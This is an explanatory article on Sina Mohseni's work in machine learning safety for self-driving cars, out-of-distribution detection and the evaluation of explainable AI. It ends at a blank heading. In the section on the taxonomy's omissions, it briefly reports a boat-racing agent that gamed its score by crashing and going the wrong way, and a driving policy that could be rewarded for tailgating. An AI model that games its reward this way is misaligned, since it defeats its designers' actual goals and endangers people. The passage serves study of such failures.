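# Sina Mohseni's work on machine learning safety and the evaluation of explainable AI

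## Who is Sina Mohseni, and why do car safety standards fit machine learning badly?

Sina Mohseni is a machine learning researcher who has published on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), meaning systems that give people reasons for their predictions or decisions, and on the safety of machine learning in products such as self-driving cars. Mohseni did the XAI work while at Texas A&M University, in collaboration with Eric Ragan, a specialist in human-computer interaction who was an assistant professor there before moving to the University of Florida. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, supported the work through its XAI programme, according to the acknowledgements of *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018). *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2020), by Mohseni,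 Zarei and Ragan, still gives Texas A&M as Mohseni's address.

By December 2019 Mohseni was also affiliated with the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), which came out that month, lists both institutions. The March 2022 version of a much longer survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), lists only NVIDIA. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa, 2022), on detecting unfamiliar inputs, came out later in 2022.

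Mohseni's safety papers start from a mismatch between the car industry's safety standards and machine learning. Engineers wrote the standards for software that people design and code line by line, but a learned model gets its behaviour from examples and fails in ways that ordinary software does not.

### How learned models fail

A model of this kind is a function with a large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of labelled examples, such as camera images that people have marked "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Developers want to know the generalization error, which is the probability that model h gives the wrong answer for an input x whose true label is y. Mohseni and colleagues write this as R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]. Nobody knows the full distribution of things a car may see, so developers estimate the error by counting mistakes on a test set of labelled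 images held back from training. The estimate is fair only if the car encounters the same mix of inputs on the road as the test set contained.

The data a model receives in use often differs from the data it was trained on. Any such difference is called distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. With s for the training data and t for the data in use, pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x) but pₛ(y|x) = pₜ(y|x). For example, if a network trained on road signs in summer is used in snow, the pixels in an image of a stop sign are different, but the correct label is still "stop sign".

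In label shift, the categories become more or less common but each one looks the same as before, so pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y) but pₛ(x|y) = pₜ(x|y). Mohseni and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which is rarer in summer X-rays than in winter ones. The same could happen with a pedestrian detector trained on motorways and then used in a city centre. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear when the object is a pedestrian as when it is something else. The chance that the shape is a pedestrian is about 4% if one object in a hundred is a pedestrian, and 50% if one in five is. A model that still assumes the motorway frequencies will dismiss shapes that a car in the city should brake for.

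An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the categories in the training data, such as a type of road sign the network was never trained on. The 2019 vehicle paper used the term more loosely to include rare objects that were in the training set but that the network failed to learn. The taxonomy uses the narrower sense.

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a wrong prediction. The change may be invisible to people, or it may be a printed patch on a physical object like a road sign. Mohseni and colleagues class such attacks as a security problem and use "safety" only for unintended hazards, though they do review some defences.

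It would help if a network reported low confidence in these situations. Most classifiers do produce a confidence score, but the score is a poor guide to error. It comes from a formula that turns raw outputs into shares adding up to 100%, so it only compares the known categories, which don't include "none of these". Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 for three kinds of sign give the leading one a confidence of about 67%. Multiplying those outputs by ten raises the figure above 99.9%, although the ranking is the same and there is no new evidence about the sign. This matters because ReLU networks, a very common design, can produce arbitrarily high confidence as inputs move away from the training data, a result Mohseni and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf.

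### Two standards and five gaps

ISO 26262 defines vehicle safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic components. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and give each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. Part 6 of the standard, on software, arranges the work in a V. Engineers work down the left side, refining safety requirements into an architecture and then into units small enough to code. They then work up the right side, testing the individual units, the combined units and the complete software against the matching levels on the left.

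A camera system can pass all of this and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 26262 does not address this failure because nothing has malfunctioned. Such hazards fall under ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), also known as ISO/PAS 21448 or SOTIF. It covers systems that work as built but perform inadequately or misread their surroundings, as well as foreseeable misuse. Developers look for unsafe scenarios, modify the design and test again until the remaining risk is acceptable.

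Mohseni wrote the vehicle paper with Mandar Pitale and Vasu Singh of NVIDIA and Zhangyang Wang of Texas A&M. They identified five mismatches between the requirements of these standards and the nature of learned models.

The first is design specification. A reviewer of ordinary software can compare the code with a written account of what it should do, but nobody can completely describe what a pedestrian looks like, so developers use examples instead. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, pointed out that a training set used as a specification is always incomplete, and that a model's agreement with it verifies nothing, since training forces that agreement. They suspected that some perception tasks cannot be fully specified even in principle. Developers can still write partial rules, such as one that no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, and use them to filter out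 false detections. Mohseni and colleagues suggest splitting a large learned component into smaller ones with narrower tasks.

The next difficulty is implementation transparency. ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace requirements through to the design, but a deep network has too many variables for anyone to inspect it that way. One substitute is a saliency map, an image marked to show which parts of the input most influenced a prediction. Using a saliency technique called VisualBackProp, Bojarski and colleagues found that a steering network had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. But no one has proved that such maps are complete enough for traceability, and Mohseni and colleagues observe that in practice designers use them to improve networks rather than to support a safety assessment.

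To test and verify ordinary code, engineers rely on coverage. They check that their tests have exercised every statement or branch and that no code is unreachable. These measures are of little use for a neural network, because a single image may run nearly all of its code while testing almost none of what it has learned. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as measuring how many of the network's neurons a test set activates. Formally proving a deep network correct is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Shallow or linear models that read a few simple sensors avoid most of these problems.

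Performance and robustness are another difficulty. SOTIF treats the model as a black box and calls for better performance, which is sensible, but how to achieve it is an unsolved research problem. Some error always remains on the test set, and the error rate on the road can be higher. Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data could ever bring the error low enough for the highest ASIL grades. They wanted the standard to require fault tolerance as well. For example, a car could use two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and a disagreement between them would signal a possible mistake.

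The last gap concerns run-time monitoring. Conventional monitors follow rules that detect a hardware error, a software crash or a departure from the conditions the system was designed for. A confident wrong label triggers none of these rules. Some measures of uncertainty are better than the confidence score, but they can be slow. One method runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Mohseni and colleagues cite an implementation for a steering network that needed 128 passes, which is a heavy load for a computer that must react in traffic.

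Salay and colleagues went through the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and analysed the 34 that apply to individual units, to see which still work for machine learning. Some carry over unchanged, such as fault injection, where testers deliberately damage a network's connections to see what happens. Others, like the code walk-through, need adapting. About 40% do not apply to learned models at all.

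Mohseni and colleagues repeat this figure as a share of all "software safety methods", but it covers only the roughly fourteen unit-level techniques. It also doesn't measure danger. For example, one of the inapplicable rules forbids using the same variable name for several purposes. A network has no variable names in that sense, so losing the rule does no harm by itself. Salay and colleagues attributed much of the misfit to a bias towards languages like C, which would also make other mature styles of programming hard to certify. The five gaps are therefore stronger evidence than the percentage that the standards fit badly. Salay and colleagues proposed stating each requirement by its intent. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted Part 6 requirement by requirement and added new ones where it left gaps.

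### Four strategies from engineering

Mohseni and co-authors left the standards as they were and collected machine learning techniques that might serve the same ends. They sorted these under four strategies from *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, by Varshney (2016). Varshney, then at IBM, defined safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk here is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities. Ordinary training minimises average error on the available data, which at best reduces risk but not epistemic uncertainty. That is enough for a website choosing news stories, which has billions of clicks to learn from and little at stake, but not for medical diagnosis. A car that must recognise pedestrians is clearly closer to medical diagnosis.

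| Strategy | Engineering example | Varshney's version for machine learning | Techniques in Mohseni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read; no features without a causal link to the outcome | Specification, transparency, formal verification |
| Safety margins | A structure that can bear more than its design load | Keeping the worst-case excess error small | Robustness to new surroundings and to corrupted images |
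| Safe fail | Fuses, dead man's switches on trains | Declining to predict and calling in a person | Uncertainty estimates; detection of likely mistakes and of OOD inputs |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Careful user interfaces; open code and data | Displays of the model's reasoning and uncertainty for the driver |

The fit is looser than the table suggests. Under inherently safe design, Mohseni and colleagues include tools such as VisualBackProp, which explain a network after the fact. A later version of Varshney's argument, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), excludes such explanations from that category because the explanation "is not the decision rule that is actually used". The disagreement matters little in practice, since the vehicle paper concedes that inherently safe AI is far off and concentrates on safety margins and safe failure.

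"Margin" has also changed its meaning. For a bridge, it is spare strength, and more is better. Varshney uses it for the difference between a model's error and the lowest error achievable under the same unknown conditions, and asks developers to keep the largest such difference small. Mohseni and colleagues use it for the difference between a model's performance in training and on the road. Their definition is easier to grasp, but it gives developers no reserve to design for, because performance on the road becomes known only after the car is in use.

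Safe fail carries over best to machine learning. If a monitor detects that the camera network is probably wrong, the car can warn the driver and hand over control, much as it would after a sensor fault. Varshney had already noted that although a model usually abstains when an input lies close to the boundary between two categories, the position of that boundary is close to guesswork in regions without training data, so distance from it means very little. A detector for unfamiliar inputs therefore needs another signal. Mohseni's group built a detector that learns extra "reject" outputs, and a separate network that predicts a steering model's errors from its saliency maps.

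### The standards since 2019

In June 2022, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, replaced the SOTIF document that the vehicle paper used. The new standard covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification of what the vehicle should do, or by inadequate performance of the components that do it. It excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262, which is similar to the distinction Mohseni and co-authors made between safety and security.

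ISO then published a document specifically about AI in December 2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. Its August 2024 draft covers deriving safety requirements, protective measures in a system's architecture, and data, all relevant to the gaps that Salay's and Mohseni's groups had described. The document is a framework for building a safety argument, and ISO states that it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. A developer who needs an OOD detector, for example, must look for one in the research literature.

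Both texts are due for revision. ISO gave ISO 21448 this status (stage 90.92) in October 2025 and gave it to ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, fourteen months after that document was published.

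## How does the safety taxonomy work, and how can a model detect unfamiliar inputs?

The 2019 vehicle paper listed a few machine learning techniques for each engineering strategy. Mohseni, Haotao Wang, Zhiding Yu, Chaowei Xiao, Zhangyang Wang and Jay Yadawa later expanded the list into a taxonomy covering about 300 papers. The taxonomy focuses on dependability, meaning a model's ability to keep its prediction errors low once it is in use.

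The taxonomy has three strategies. Inherently safe design means trying to build models that make no errors in their intended setting, or that engineers can prove make none. Enhancing performance and robustness means lowering the error rate on familiar data and under distribution shift. Run-time error detection means spotting likely mistakes while the model is running, so that the system can fall back to a safe state. Each strategy has three solutions, and the nine solutions together contain 26 kinds of technique.

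Mohseni and co-authors suggest that designers use the taxonomy as a checklist. The last column below applies the checklist to an imaginary team's pedestrian detector, which relies on only two techniques. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. Confidence calibration adjusts the model's confidence scores to match how often it is right.

| Strategy | Solution | Techniques | Example team |
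|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Model transparency | Visualisation tools; explanations of the whole model or of one prediction | None |
| | Design specification | Specifying the model; specifying its environment | None |
| | Verification and testing | Formal and semi-formal verification; formal testing; end-to-end simulation | None |
| Performance and robustness | Robust architecture | Model capacity; structure and operations | None |
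| | Robust training | Regularisation; pretraining; adversarial training; generalising to new domains | None |
| | Data sampling and augmentation | Active learning; extra weight on hard examples; data cleansing; augmentation | Augmentation |
| Run-time error detection | Prediction uncertainty | Calibration; uncertainty estimation | Calibration |
| | OOD detection | Distance-based, classification-based and density-based detectors | None |
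| | Adversarial detection and guards | Detecting attacks; cleaning the input | None |

### How three of the techniques work

Formal verification is part of inherently safe design. To prove that a change in lighting cannot alter a network's answer, engineers can feed the network ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose lighting can vary a pixel's brightness x between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron computes 2x − 0.5. Its output must then lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a range for the final score. If that whole range falls on the "pedestrian" side, the answer holds for every lighting level within the limits, including those nobody tested. But simple range arithmetic ignores how neurons' values depend on one another, so the ranges grow too wide and the proof can fail even when lighting cannot change the answer. One improved method in the survey handles up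 to 10,000 nodes, which is small for a vision network.

Adversarial training is a way to improve robustness. For each training image x with label y, an algorithm searches for the change δ, no larger than ε at any pixel, that most increases the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is). Training then minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and this worst-case loss:

(1 − λ) · L(f(x), y) + λ · max L(f(x + δ), y)

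Here f is the network and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search makes training much slower and protects only against the kind of change it searches for. The survey also cites evidence that training a model to be robust to one kind of distribution shift can make it worse on another.

Run-time error detection often starts with calibration. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a number T before converting them into confidence scores. A T above 1 lowers inflated scores, such as those produced by multiplying every raw output by ten. The top label stays the same, so calibration doesn't correct mistakes by itself. It helps because the system can decline to predict when confidence is below a threshold, though it then answers less often.

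### What a completed checklist would show

The example team has used two of the three strategies, two of the nine solutions and two of the 26 techniques. It has used nothing under inherently safe design, so it hasn't written down the distances and lighting the detector must handle or searched systematically for scenes where the detector fails. It also has no OOD detector to flag objects outside the training categories. Calibration isn't a reliable substitute, because scores that are accurate on familiar images can be misleading on unfamiliar ones.

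Filling all nine rows would not prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. A cell records that the team used a technique, but not how well it worked. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a run-time monitor catches half of those misses, one pedestrian in 2,000 still goes undetected. Whether that is tolerable depends on facts the table doesn't record, such as how many pedestrians the car meets, how fast it is travelling and whether another sensor would detect them.

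Mohseni and co-authors advise developers to combine strategies, since no technique guarantees error-free performance. They add that the techniques also support each other. For example, scenes that cause failures in simulation can go into the training set. Combining techniques helps less when they share a weakness, as they do for the example team, which applies both of its techniques to one network and one collection of images.

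The survey also recommends a thorough hazard and risk assessment for each learned component, and limits on what the component may do. For instance, the team could let the car rely on its detector only in daylight and at low speed. This is probably the more useful advice for a team with a weak model, because limits reduce the harm from an error even if the error rate stays the same.

Mohseni and colleagues left attacks out of their 2019 table, but the later one includes adversarial training and a row for detecting or neutralising attacks. The survey still classes attackers as a security threat, but it counts the errors they cause as a failure of dependability. A tick in the row for attacks deserves some caution, because many defences alter the input, for example by compressing the image. They work only by hiding information that common attacks use, and stronger attacks get past them.

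The table does not cover procedural safeguards, although the survey stresses interface design that keeps users aware of a system's limits. A team could fill in every row and still build a system whose driver does not know when to take over.

### Does the taxonomy leave out a system's goals?

One objection is that the taxonomy covers single components and largely omits the goals of the system they belong to. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divide the field more broadly into four problems:

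- robustness, or withstanding unusual events and attacks
- monitoring, or detecting hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities
- alignment, or building models that pursue human values which are hard to specify
- systemic safety, or reducing dangers in the setting where people use the models, such as cyberattacks

The taxonomy covers much of robustness and part of monitoring. It has no row for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training, or for abilities that developers did not expect. The closest it comes to alignment is design specification, where a typical requirement is that an image's label should stay the same after a specified distortion. It has no category that corresponds to systemic safety.

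The omission matters most for systems that choose actions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Better image recognition would not have helped, because the problem was that the score was a bad substitute for winning the race.

The objection is correct about the taxonomy's coverage, but Mohseni and co-authors set out only to review techniques for dependability. The gap matters little for a pedestrian detector, because it has a correct answer to find. It is serious for a learned driving policy, which could satisfy every row of the taxonomy while being rewarded for following other cars too closely. Detection methods are still partly useful in such cases, since Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that anomaly detectors could help people decide when to stop an agent that is exploiting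 a flawed objective.

### Training a classifier to reject outliers

Mohseni's own detectors fall under run-time error detection. The survey describes three types of out-of-distribution detector. Distance-based detectors compare an input's internal features with those of the training data. Density-based detectors estimate how probable the input is, but these estimates have proved unreliable for images. Classification-based detectors get their score from the classifier itself, which makes them fast.

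Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) used the classification-based approach in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They added reject classes to the classifier, which are extra outputs for inputs that fit none of the real categories.

Training has two steps. The network first learns its real categories from labelled images in the usual way. It then trains on a mixture of those images and a large collection of outliers, with the loss

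L = L_in + λ · L_out

L_in is the average of −log P(correct category) over the labelled images. L_out is the average of −log P(target reject class) over the outliers. The researchers set λ to 5 and used five times as many outliers as labelled images in each batch. The labelled images stop the network from forgetting the real categories.

The network generates its own training targets for the outliers because nobody has labelled them with reject classes. If its highest output for an outlier is a reject class, that class becomes the target, and if it is a real category, the algorithm picks a reject class at random. The paper therefore calls the method self-supervised, although developers must still supply images they know to be outliers.

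At test time, the OOD score is the sum of the reject-class probabilities. For example, a network might output 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for three real categories, and 0.35 and 0.20 for two reject classes. The score is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would reject the input. If an outlier image produced the same outputs during training, the target would be the reject class with 0.35, and L_out for that image would be −ln 0.35, or about 1.05.

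Mohseni and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 categories), SVHN (house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The training outliers were handwritten letters for MNIST and images from 80 Million Tiny Images for the other three. The test outliers came from other datasets. The baselines were the ordinary confidence score and Outlier Exposure, a 2018 method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that trains a classifier to give outliers low confidence in every category.

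The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The first three rows of the table below show averages over five sets of test outliers.

| Training images and test outliers | Confidence score | Outlier Exposure | Reject classes |
|---|---|---|---|
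| SVHN, average | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, average | 0.887 | 0.959 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100, average | 0.730 | 0.814 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers | 0.753 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

On MNIST, the reject classes detected outliers almost perfectly. Their AUROC fell by less than 0.005 on a mixture of outliers from several datasets. Two other detectors, ODIN and a method based on Mahalanobis distance, need tuning on samples of the outliers they will encounter. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, their AUROC fell by 0.14 and 0.26, respectively, on the mixture.

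The reject-class detector's advantage over Outlier Exposure almost disappears in the last row of the table, which pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. These datasets contain similar photographs but share no categories. To catch 95% of the outliers, the detector also had to reject 58% of the ordinary images, a rate that would make it of little use in a car that hands back control whenever it rejects an image.

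Detection also depends on the choice of outliers. The CIFAR images came from Tiny Images, so the training outliers resembled them closely even after the researchers removed the shared pictures. Replacing Tiny Images with ImageNet, another large photograph collection, lowered the average AUROC from 0.974 to 0.904 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.882 to 0.850 for CIFAR-100. Blending the ImageNet pictures with training images recovered only about 0.01 in each case.

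The number of reject classes had little effect on CIFAR-10, where AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.003 across the numbers tried. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation was 0.054, which is most of the method's 0.069 lead over Outlier Exposure. The paper calls the effect mild, but a developer would have to tune the number for each new task.

### Detection without an outlier set

Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed the need for outliers. They transformed the training images in up to seven ways, including rotation, blurring and colour changes, and trained the network on extra tasks. Some tasks were to identify which version of a transformation had been applied, such as a rotation of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and others were to classify the object in the transformed image. All the tasks shared the same internal features.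 The rationale is that a network that can detect whether a truck is upside down must have learned more about trucks than one that can only label them, which makes unfamiliar objects easier to separate from familiar ones.

The best transformations depend on the dataset. Rotation was the most effective for CIFAR-10 but among the least effective for CIFAR-100. The method therefore searches for the set of transformations that gives the lowest classification loss on held-out ordinary images, then adjusts the weight of each task. In one test, including outliers in this search raised AUROC only from 0.931 to 0.932.

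The system scores an input by combining the category predictions from the main and extra tasks and measuring how far they are from an even spread. A nearly even spread suggests an unfamiliar object. The system's average AUROC over six outlier sets was 0.957 for CIFAR-10, 0.844 for CIFAR-100 and 0.967 for ImageNet-30, a set of larger photographs in 30 categories. An ordinary classifier scored 0.890, 0.768 and 0.870.

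The results behind these averages vary widely. For CIFAR-100, adding the category tasks to the transformation tasks raised AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.793 to 0.916, but lowered it against pictures of textures from 0.855 to 0.780. The method also needs long training and a lot of memory. When Mohseni and colleagues compared eight detectors trained on CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure averaged 0.962, slightly higher than their method. A developer with a suitable outlier set may therefore do better with Outlier Exposure.

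### Predicting a steering network's errors

Both detectors work mainly with categories. A steering network instead outputs an angle, with no confidence score, and it can make mistakes even on familiar roads. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict the size of the steering error from the steering network's saliency map for each camera image.

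The researchers used 54,000 frames from one front camera. An accurate steering network makes too few mistakes for the second network to learn from, so they generated the saliency maps with a weakly trained steering network. They counted a steering error above five degrees as unsafe and measured how many unsafe errors the second network detected. They then repeated the test with camera images in place of the maps.

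| Steering angle | Caught from saliency maps | Caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle curves, but even there the predictor missed more than half of the unsafe errors. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, a serious gap because a predictor that warned the driver at every frame would score 100%. Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary. A well-trained steering network may also fail in different places from the weak one that supplied the training examples.

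### Outliers that resemble the training data

Researchers call an outlier "near" if it looks like the training data and "far" if it is visibly different. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives an unseen dog breed as an example of a near outlier for a model trained on other breeds. The earlier taxonomy notes that detectors do much worse on near outliers. In Mohseni's 2021 comparison, the AUROC of a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how a network's internal features vary together, fell from 0.995 on far outliers to 0.790 on near ones. The AUROC of Shifting Transformation Learning fell only from 0.966 to 0.941.

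*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that advanced detectors bring substantial gains on far outliers but still only marginal ones on near outliers. It nevertheless considers training on outliers promising. Choosing those outliers is difficult because, according to *AP-OOD* (2026), developers can rarely find examples that fully represent what a model will meet in use. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen set may miss the fine distinctions needed to detect near outliers, and that making one classifier accommodate many kinds of outlier can reduce its ordinary accuracy. Both criticisms apply to reject classes, and the drop with ImageNet shows the effect of a poorly matched set. Some newer methods avoid the need for real outliers by drawing on the knowledge of large language models.

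In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors that developers can add to a finished classifier. They used 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one network design but were trained by different methods. Outliers that resembled the training data were the hardest to detect, and no detector was best everywhere. The match between detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor alone. As classifiers became more accurate, detection improved up to a point and then declined slightly.

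Krumpl and colleagues did not test reject classes or any other detector trained on outliers, so their study doesn't show how Mohseni's methods rank today. But it weakens any conclusion drawn from a single network and training method, including the 2020 results for each dataset.

Their study also supports keeping prediction uncertainty and OOD detection as separate rows in the taxonomy. On familiar images, the ordinary confidence score separated a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85. The Gram-matrix detector was one of the most consistent at finding outliers, but it scored 0.50 at detecting those mistakes, no better than chance. A car that used it alone would have no reliable warning when the network misclassified an ordinary pedestrian.

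## How should explainable AI be designed and evaluated?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags predictions that may be wrong. An explanation is meant to help a person judge a prediction, which is harder to test because an explanation can be accurate without being clear, or the reverse. In their survey of explainable AI, Mohseni, Niloofar Zarei and Eric Ragan collected the ways researchers had tried to test explanations.

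Mohseni and his colleagues found that researchers in different fields used the same words for different aims. Machine learning researchers often call a technique "interpretable" when it explains a network that nobody can read directly. Some researchers in human-computer interaction treat "transparent" and "explainable" as synonyms, while others point out that a system can explain a decision without revealing the whole computation. Evaluation methods also differ between fields. Machine learning researchers usually run numerical tests on explanations, whereas researchers in visualisation and human-computer interaction usually study the people who read them.

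For their survey, Mohseni and colleagues started with 40 papers and recorded ten attributes of each, such as the intended user and the type of evaluation. They added 80 papers by searching outwards from these, then another 80 to fill thinly covered categories. They give the total as 226, although the three rounds add up to 200. Their main table covers 42 papers that both design and evaluate an explainable AI system. Because they chose the last 80 papers for balance, the survey is a better guide to which methods exist than to how common each one is.

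### Users, goals and measures

The survey divides users into three groups, assigns them eight design goals (G1 to G8), and identifies five kinds of evaluation measure.

| Users | Design goals | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI novices, who use AI products but know little about machine learning | G1 algorithmic transparency; G2 user trust and reliance; G3 bias mitigation; G4 privacy awareness | Mental model; usefulness and satisfaction; trust and reliance; human-AI task performance |
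| Data experts, who use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research | G5 model visualisation and inspection; G6 model tuning and selection | Task performance; usefulness and satisfaction, often in case studies; computational measures |
| AI experts, who design the models and explanation methods | G7 model interpretability; G8 model debugging | Computational measures; task performance; usefulness and satisfaction, often in case studies |

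Different users' goals overlap. For example, a loan applicant and an engineer may both want to find bias in a lending model, but the applicant needs to know whether one decision was fair, and the engineer needs to find the fault in the training data.

Mohseni and colleagues describe G2 ambiguously, both as improving trust and as helping users calibrate their view of a system's accuracy. These aims conflict when the system performs poorly, because a good explanation should then lower trust.

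### What each measure can show

A mental model is a user's idea of how a system works and when it will fail. Researchers study it through interviews and questionnaires, or by asking people to predict the system's outputs or mistakes. Prediction is the harder test, since people can describe a system fluently and still be surprised by what it does. In a game that paid players according to their scores, Bansal and colleagues found that people became worse at predicting a model's failures as the model and its data grew more complicated. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the user knows why the system produced the output, and someone may understand the system only in familiar situations.

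Researchers usually measure usefulness and satisfaction through ratings, interviews and expert case studies, and they also record how long people take and how much they engage with the explanations. These methods can show that an explanation isn't worth reading, as Bunt and colleagues, whose work the survey cites, found for some everyday recommendations on Amazon and YouTube. However, they can't establish whether an explanation is true. In a study that used an AI assistant to teach chess, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*) found that most explanations raised satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness.

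To measure trust and reliance, researchers ask people how much they trust the system or count how often they follow its advice (compliance). Mohseni and colleagues classify perceived competence and perceived understandability as objective measures, but both are opinions, and only compliance is behaviour. They also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because it changes with experience. To tell from ratings or compliance whether the trust is deserved, researchers also need to know how accurate the system is. For example, if a system is right 60 times out of 100 and a user accepts 90 of its recommendations, at least 30 of those were wrong.

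Task performance is closer to what most users care about. Researchers measure it by success rates, completion times, or the accuracy of a model after people have adjusted it. But overall performance can hide a harmful effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a later experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People and AI together performed better than the AI alone, but explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's decisions even when those decisions were wrong.

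Computational measures mainly test fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. This is a particular concern for post-hoc explainers, which are separate from the model they explain. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their explainer, LIME, on decision trees and simple regression models, where they could read which features the model used and check whether LIME found them. This test has a definite right answer, but it doesn't work for a deep network.

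Another test is to delete the features that an explanation marks as important. Suppose a detector is 90% confident that a news story is fake. If deleting the three marked words lowers its confidence to 40%, and deleting three other words lowers it only to 88%, the marked words probably mattered. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, describe two ways this test can mislead. Confidence may fall because the altered input is unnatural, or it may stay high because the model can use a similar feature that remains. The test also doesn't show whether a person would understand the explanation.

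### Designing inwards and evaluating outwards

Mohseni and colleagues arranged the goals and measures in a framework of three nested layers, each with design tasks and a matching evaluation.

| Layer | Design guidelines | Evaluation guideline |
|---|---|---|
| System goals (outer) | 1. Determine the goals. 2. Decide what to explain. | 3. Evaluate system outcomes. |
| Explainable interface (middle) | 4. Decide how to explain. | 5. Evaluate explanation usefulness. |
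| Interpretable algorithm (inner) | 6. Design the interpretability technique. | 7. Evaluate model trustworthiness. |

Design starts at the outer layer and evaluation starts at the inner one, so a team would follow the guidelines in the order 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 5, 3, and repeat steps as problems appear.

The survey's example is a news website assistant that detects fake stories and explains its predictions. Eight university researchers with backgrounds in AI, visualisation and human-computer interaction worked on it for a year. Its users were ordinary readers of news. The researchers wanted the explanations to improve readers' reliance on the assistant and their mental models of it, and hoped that readers would learn its weaknesses and report them.

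The second guideline concerns the content of the explanations. The survey lists six types, which for a fake news detector would answer these questions:

- How: how does the detector work overall?
- Why: which words led it to flag this story?
- Why-not: why didn't it classify the story as true?
- What-if: what would it predict if the headline were different?
- How-to: what changes to the story would reverse the prediction?
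- What-else: which similar stories get the same prediction?

Some of these explanations may be impossible to provide. For example, a news reader could not follow a complete "how" explanation of a deep network, so the interface designers and machine learning engineers had to choose together which explanation to provide. The designers then mocked up their three best designs, watched a few people use them, and kept the one people understood best.

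At the inner layer, a team chooses a model and, if the model is too complex to understand directly, an explainer. The news team had to clean up noisy saliency maps and reconcile contradictory explanations from the detector's several models. It also hid words with very low importance scores, which made the explanations clearer but less complete.

Evaluation then began with the model and its explanations. The researchers read the explanations and found mislabelled and irrelevant articles in the training data. Removing these articles improved the detector. The researchers next ran small studies in which each participant tried several interface designs. Finally, they ran several large studies with novices recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They measured the novices' trust, how often they agreed with the assistant, whether the stories they shared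 were true, and how well they could guess the assistant's predictions.

The team discovered an imbalance between fake and true stories in the training data only after a round of these final studies, while analysing users' mental models. The imbalance made the detector more confident when it predicted "fake". This supports the advice to work in cycles, since the fault was in the inner layer but was found in the outer one. It also suggests that the inner checks were too weak. Comparing the detector's average confidence on fake and true stories might have exposed the problem without any participants. Guideline 7 calls for checking fidelity, but the account of the project describes only researchers reviewing explanations by eye, with no numerical test of fidelity.

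### Why fidelity comes before user studies

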